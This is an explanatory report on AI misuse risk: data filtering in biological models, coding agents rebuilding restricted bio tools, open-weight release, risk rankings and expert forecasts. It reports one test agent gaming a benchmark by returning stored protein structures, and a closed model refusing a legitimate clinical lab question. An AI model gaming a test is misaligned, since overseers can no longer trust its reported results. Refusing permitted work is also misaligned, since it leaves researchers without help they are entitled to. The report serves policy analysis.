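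The protection also didn't last. The researchers restored nearly all of the lost ability by training the filtered models on the missing proteins, which took only a modest amount of computing. Larger models took more work to restore, but even the largest took little. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". Wei, Siegel and Henderson had raised similar doubts, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, about filtering biological models that anyone can download and modify.

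The result contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because that study compared filtering with methods that people can undo almost at once. Filtering could be far better than those methods and still be undone by someone who tries a little longer. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that restoring the text model in *Deep Ignorance* would also have taken little computing.

But restoring an ability requires the missing data and some skill in machine learning. Protein sequences are easy to find in public databases. Text that explains a dangerous procedure may be harder to collect, and a novice may not know which text is correct. The effect of filtering should therefore last longer where the data is scarce, and filtering should stop novices more reliably than experts. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading chatbots, so the result doesn't show how well filtering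 would hold up in them.

### Whether agents can rebuild restricted tools

A developer who doubts that filtering will last can keep a biological tool private and give access only to people it has checked. This works only if outsiders can't build their own. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black note in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists used to separate the danger that chatbots would give novices basic knowledge from the danger that specialised biological tools would let experts do more harm. Coding agents connect the two, because a general-purpose agent could help someone modify a specialised tool or build a new one.

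*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether four coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three biological tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. It received the training data and either the tool's full paper or only the abstract. Two of the agents ran on closed models and two on open-weight ones. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

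| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| Molecular design tool whose code is private | All four agents matched its score |
| Tool that designs protein sequences | The best agent beat its score by up to 12.5%, and the weakest reached 82% at best |
| The most complex tool, which generates protein structures | No clear success |

On the most complex tool, one agent scored well only because it returned known protein structures from a stored list instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. Another reached 60% of the original score, but nearly all of its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins.

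The two successes also call for some caution. The agents rebuilt specific functions and tuned them to a single score, so beating the original on that score doesn't mean they built a better tool. The protein sequence tool's code is public, and the models may have reproduced parts of it from their training data. This is less of a problem for the private tool, but its score measured only whether the molecules were valid, and valid molecules turned out to be easy to produce.

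Even so, withholding the details of the private tool's method gave its developer little protection on this measure, because the agents did about as well with the abstract alone as with the full paper. But the researchers gave the agents the training data. Collecting and cleaning that data would make the job harder, and someone who couldn't get it might fail. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that controls on access may weaken as agents improve. For now, a developer who wants to keep a tool restricted probably has more reason to protect its training data than its description.

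### The case for open release

Open-weight models have many legitimate users. Safety researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, and AISI's own transparency team uses them. Scientists can also get answers that closed models refuse to give. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic tests, which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models answered it, and the expert who wrote the question gave two of them 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question graded by one person is weak evidence about which models are better, but it shows that a researcher blocked by a closed model can have a good alternative.

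A clinic that runs a downloaded model also keeps its patient records away from AI companies and their monitoring. Users are more independent too, because the developer can't change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no such protection when Anthropic switched it off in June 2026. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that the clearest reason for open models is to keep a few companies from gaining too much power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a company that controls a technology everyone depends on can also misuse it.

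Open-weight models can help defenders as well. Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A small organisation may not qualify for the security programme of a company that sells closed models, or may be unable to wait for approval during an attack. Anthropic, which warned about GLM-5.3, also says defenders can benefit from the model's abilities.

The public argument is partly commercial. The same article describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as wanting more open American models and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as favouring caution. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to models that people can't download. Both men may be sincere, but each one's company could benefit from the position he takes.

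Some of these benefits don't require the newest and most dangerous abilities. A clinic that wants to summarise records privately can use a model that is poor at hacking. Defence is the hardest case, because the same ability to find flaws helps both defenders and attackers. *Beyond the Binary* therefore proposes basing each model's openness on its tested risks. A developer might publish a less capable model completely but offer a more dangerous one only through its own service. Casper also describes publishing part of a model and keeping the rest on the developer's own computers, though the problem of making this secure and efficient is still unsolved.

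A developer can also offer a model as a service first and release the weights later. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3, and AISI and CAISI published their first results four days before the weights were due. That was enough time for a preliminary test, but not for defenders to act on the results. A gap of several months would help far more, although the developer would lose some of the attention and users it hopes to gain by releasing the weights.

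One developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model, and no common standard prevents this. In August 2026, the US government introduced voluntary safety checks before release, but they don't cover open models, according to SUN MEDIA (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet. Such checks matter most for open-weight models, because testers have to find any serious danger before people download the model.

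## Which kinds of misuse are most worrying

Testers can't look for every danger before a release, so developers and governments have to decide which kinds of misuse matter most. The usual rule is to multiply a harm's likelihood by its severity and devote effort in proportion to the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management.

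Three other criteria help determine how worrying a misuse of AI is. The first is how much AI adds, because a developer can prevent only the harm that its model contributes. The second is whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can refund a defrauded customer and tighten its checks, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. The third is whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, because if it does, the total harm may not rise.

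Comparing different harms also requires a common scale, and that involves value judgements. Saeri and colleagues used a five-level scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group. On this scale, an attack that kills eight people is "substantial", the third level, while a privacy breach affecting more than a million people is "severe", the fourth. Mali's surveillance platform, which covers about 25 million SIM cards, would therefore probably rank above the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The fourth level also covers from about 100 deaths to a million, so a large bombing can rank the same as an epidemic.

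The table below applies the five criteria to AI misuse. E marks entries based mainly on records, trials or tests, and J marks judgements.

| Kind of misuse | Likelihood | Worst case | What AI adds | Can anyone undo the harm? | Do defenders gain as much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very low in any one year (J) | Millions of deaths (J) | Little for novices in a 2025 laboratory trial (E), perhaps more for trained people now (J) | No, and an outbreak can keep spreading (E) | Probably not, since vaccines and hospitals take time to prepare (J) |
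| Cyberattack | Happens all the time (E) | About $100 billion in damage (J) | Much of the labour, and in some tests the whole attack (E) | Often, but stolen data stays stolen (E) | Perhaps eventually, but attackers gain first (J) |
| Conventional violence | More than 30 public cases by July 2026 (E) | Hundreds of deaths in one attack, rarely thousands (E) | Unknown, probably modest (J) | No (E) | Partly, if AI companies warn the police (J) |
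| Fraud | Happens all the time (E) | Tens of billions of dollars a year, spread over many victims (J) | Cheap labour and convincing fakes (E) | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money (J) | Partly, since banks can screen payments (J) |
| Sexual imagery | Happens all the time (E) | Lasting harm to very many people, including children (J) | Nearly all the skill a casual offender needs (E) | Rarely, because copies spread (E) | Probably not (J) |
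| Propaganda | Happens all the time (E) | Riots or a changed election (J) | Volume and speed, but seldom an audience (E) | Partly, through corrections (J) | Unclear (J) |

Biological weapons are the most worrying misuse if ranked by worst case, but fraud, sexual imagery or cyberattack comes first if ranked by likelihood. There is also a strong case for putting sexual imagery first based on how much AI adds. Cyberattack ranks high on all three criteria, so its position depends least on which one is chosen. Both the likelihood and the worst case for biological weapons are matters of judgement.

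Everything in the column on defenders is also judgement. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, most of whom had worked for the US government. Respondents were optimistic about AI in computer defence but expected attackers to benefit first. They also warned that defences against chemical and biological misuse can't improve as fast as AI is making that misuse easier. About half (51%) put automated disinformation among the top three threats, although most of the influence operations in Anthropic's report found little or no audience.

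### When a rare catastrophe outweighs common attacks

Many people worry most about biological attacks because even a small chance of one can mean more expected deaths than frequent, smaller attacks. As an invented example, suppose AI creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10 million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose AI also makes 20 conventional attacks a year deadlier, each killing 10 more people, which adds 200 deaths a year. Biological attacks then account for 50 times as many expected deaths, even though they kill nobody in 999 years out of 1,000.

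The order reverses if the yearly chance of the biological attack is below 1 in 50,000, because 10 million divided by 50,000 is 200. The dispute is therefore largely about a probability that nobody can measure well. Even 50 years without an attack would barely help distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 50,000, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be 95% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

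The order also depends on the estimate for conventional attacks. If AI added 2,000 deaths a year instead of 200, the order would reverse at 1 in 5,000.

Expected harm measures the size of a problem, not how much the next safeguard would reduce it. In the first example, a filter that removed 1% of the biological risk would save 100 lives a year on average, as would a measure that halved the extra deaths from conventional attacks. A developer that has already spent heavily on biology might find the second easier.

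### Rival rankings

Developers and government institutes generally treat biological and cyber catastrophe as the most worrying kinds of misuse. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that companies' safety policies for their most capable models cover only especially severe risks, though the companies also try to manage lesser harms such as abusive content. The main argument for this ranking is that society can learn from a wave of fraud and recover, while the first engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned from it.

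Critics can reply that a catastrophe is much easier to imagine than to cause. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026, estimates that an attack on the grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The main obstacle for attackers would be coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and that a $10 billion attack may be a more useful threshold.

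The reply is weaker for worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms released in 2017 did about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) in damage, and that worse versions could have done around $100 billion. That is only about ten times the damage NotPetya did. Biology has no comparable precedent, since no terrorist has ever caused a large epidemic.

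#### Conventional attacks

In a September 2026 Breaking Defense article, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst ranks conventional attacks about as high as weapons of mass destruction, arguing that companies should consider a threat's probability as well as its size. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and many of their attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics.

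The best objection to giving conventional attacks and catastrophes equal importance is that conventional attacks kill far fewer people. Brobst counts 5 deaths from the Boston Marathon bombing and 168 from the Oklahoma City bombing. If AI made an attack like the first as deadly as the second, 163 more people would die. It would take about 61 such attacks a year to match the 10,000 expected deaths in the invented example. Brobst's case for equal importance is therefore strongest if the chance of a catastrophe is very low, or if companies can prevent conventional attacks much more easily.

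Some of Brobst's proposals would probably prevent little, such as stronger safeguards on using AI to translate weapons manuals. Brobst imagines militants translating the manual of a captured foreign machine gun, but they could use ordinary translation software or a downloaded model instead. Brobst also recommends working with the police to identify terrorists' accounts, which looks more promising because it could stop an attack even if AI had contributed very little to it.

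#### Harms that are already happening

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism puts present harms first, arguing that unlikely catastrophes get most of the attention and money in AI safety while people already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. Hadley mainly criticises the fear that an AI system will escape human control, which isn't misuse, but the complaint about funding also applies to biological misuse.

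In a World Economic Forum survey, chief executives ranked online fraud as their top concern in computer security, and 73% of all respondents said it had affected them or someone in their network in 2025. Because the 73% counts fraud against anyone in a respondent's network, the rate per person could be much lower. If each network contains 50 people, a yearly rate of about 2.6% per person would produce the same figure. The 73% also includes fraud that didn't involve AI.

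One answer to Hadley is that worrying about catastrophes does not necessarily make people worry less about present harms. According to the University of Zurich, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that people remained aware of AI's present harms after seeing apocalyptic warnings. This finding weakens the argument about public attention but not the one about budgets.

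Banks, police forces and charities already work on fraud and abuse, while AI companies largely decide how much their own models help with dangerous biology. That is a reason for companies to concentrate on biology even if fraud does more damage today. The reason is weaker for sexual imagery, because a company that runs an image generator can prevent much of the casual abuse itself.

### What forecasters expect

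Nobody has recorded an epidemic that someone caused with AI's help, so researchers ask specialists and superforecasters to estimate how likely one is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a July 2025 study with 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question before and after they learned the result of Active Site's laboratory trial.

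In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) instead estimated each stage of an attack by one person or a very small group and combined the results. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Yearly chance without the AI advance | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | 0.3% | 1.5%, if AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test |
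| 77 experts and superforecasters | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7%, if AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), if AI greatly helps with laboratory work and planning |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), on the same condition |

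The central estimates are fairly close, but individual forecasters disagree widely. The middle half of the answers that Parry and colleagues first received ranged from 0.005% to 1%. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, that means between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Two forecasters within this range could therefore disagree about whether the risk exceeds the 200 deaths from conventional attacks in the invented example. Their answers also include laboratory accidents, so AI misuse accounts for only part of the estimated risk.

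Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI gave that much help and nobody added safeguards. The increase of 12,000 is close to the invented 10,000. But the 90% range for the 14,000 estimate is 1,200 to 305,000. Active Site's trial also did not show that the models of 2025 gave novices this kind of help.

Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk would then be 1.5%. Yet the later panel's median estimate was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the laboratory trial. The comparison is rough because the panels and questions differed, but it suggests that a high score on a written test raised the risk less than the experts had assumed.

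The later panel overestimated how much AI would help in that trial. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The trial's 15 most accurate forecasters also estimated a lower outbreak risk, 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

Experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This agrees with the Nuclear Threat Initiative article's claim that the risk is manageable, but the experts also assumed that the most capable models would stay closed.

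#### Cyberattacks and broader catastrophes

Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters per round about cyberattacks between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked what would happen if a model that anyone could download let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the most powerful attack software within three months. In that scenario, the median forecast of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late because of Claude Mythos.

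Saeri and colleagues got much higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.0% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, or about 4.6% a year. They gave a 12% chance by 2030 if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

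Part of the gap comes from the definition of a catastrophe, which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The category also includes weapons that states use in war. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9% but the median is 1%. The experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, so an expert who thought the chance was 0.3% would have had to give the top level 0.3 points.

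In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. But much of that probability concerns accidents, because forecasters most often named cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure as the likely cause, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

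The same survey suggests that ordinary crime could be as costly as a rare cyber catastrophe. The median expert expected losses from internet crime reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The difference of $24 billion a year is of the same order of magnitude as the expected damage from worms in Halstead and Righetti's survey, although the crime figure covers losses reported in the United States and the worm figure covers damage worldwide.

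### When the powerful misuse AI

These rankings mostly concern people who have little power until AI helps them. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that "misuse" can also mean people who are already powerful using AI to gain far more control over everyone else. A head of government could use it to overturn the constitution and surveil the whole population, or the head of an AI company could use the company's strongest model to seize power.

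Refusal training and filters restrict an AI company's customers, but they do little to prevent misuse by the company's leaders or by a government that took control of it, since either could order staff to switch the safeguards off. Shlegeris worries that people who work on safeguards against terrorists may think they have dealt with the most serious kinds of misuse when they have addressed only one.

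Refusals may still help a little. Suppose a company keeps a version of its model without safeguards, records every use of it and requires two people to approve access. If the ordinary version refused to help with a coup, a chief executive who wanted that help would have to turn to the restricted version, and so leave evidence or persuade a colleague. Without that refusal, nobody else might notice. But refusals would not stop a government from using AI for routine work such as sorting messages, even to find dissidents.

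Shlegeris therefore recommends other measures. Companies can disclose more about what they are building, so that a small group can't gain a decisive advantage in secret. They can also protect their models from theft and from misuse by their own staff. These measures don't help much against a government that takes over a model openly and with legal authority. Courts, legislatures and elections would have to restrain such a government.

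The surveillance cases in Anthropic's report fall between the two meanings. The people behind them worked for states or served them, but they used Claude as customers, so Anthropic could ban their accounts. However, a ban did not stop Mali's platform.

Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave the concentration of power an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is three points below their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, a difference well within the uncertainty, though the category also includes unintended economic inequality. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid AI progress would be followed by two of today's eight largest democratic economies becoming authoritarian by 2040.

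Some safeguards against terrorists could make this second danger worse. If only approved organisations can use the strongest models, criminals find them harder to get, but the companies and governments that decide who is approved gain power over everyone else. Monitoring users' conversations also gives these companies and governments information about their critics.
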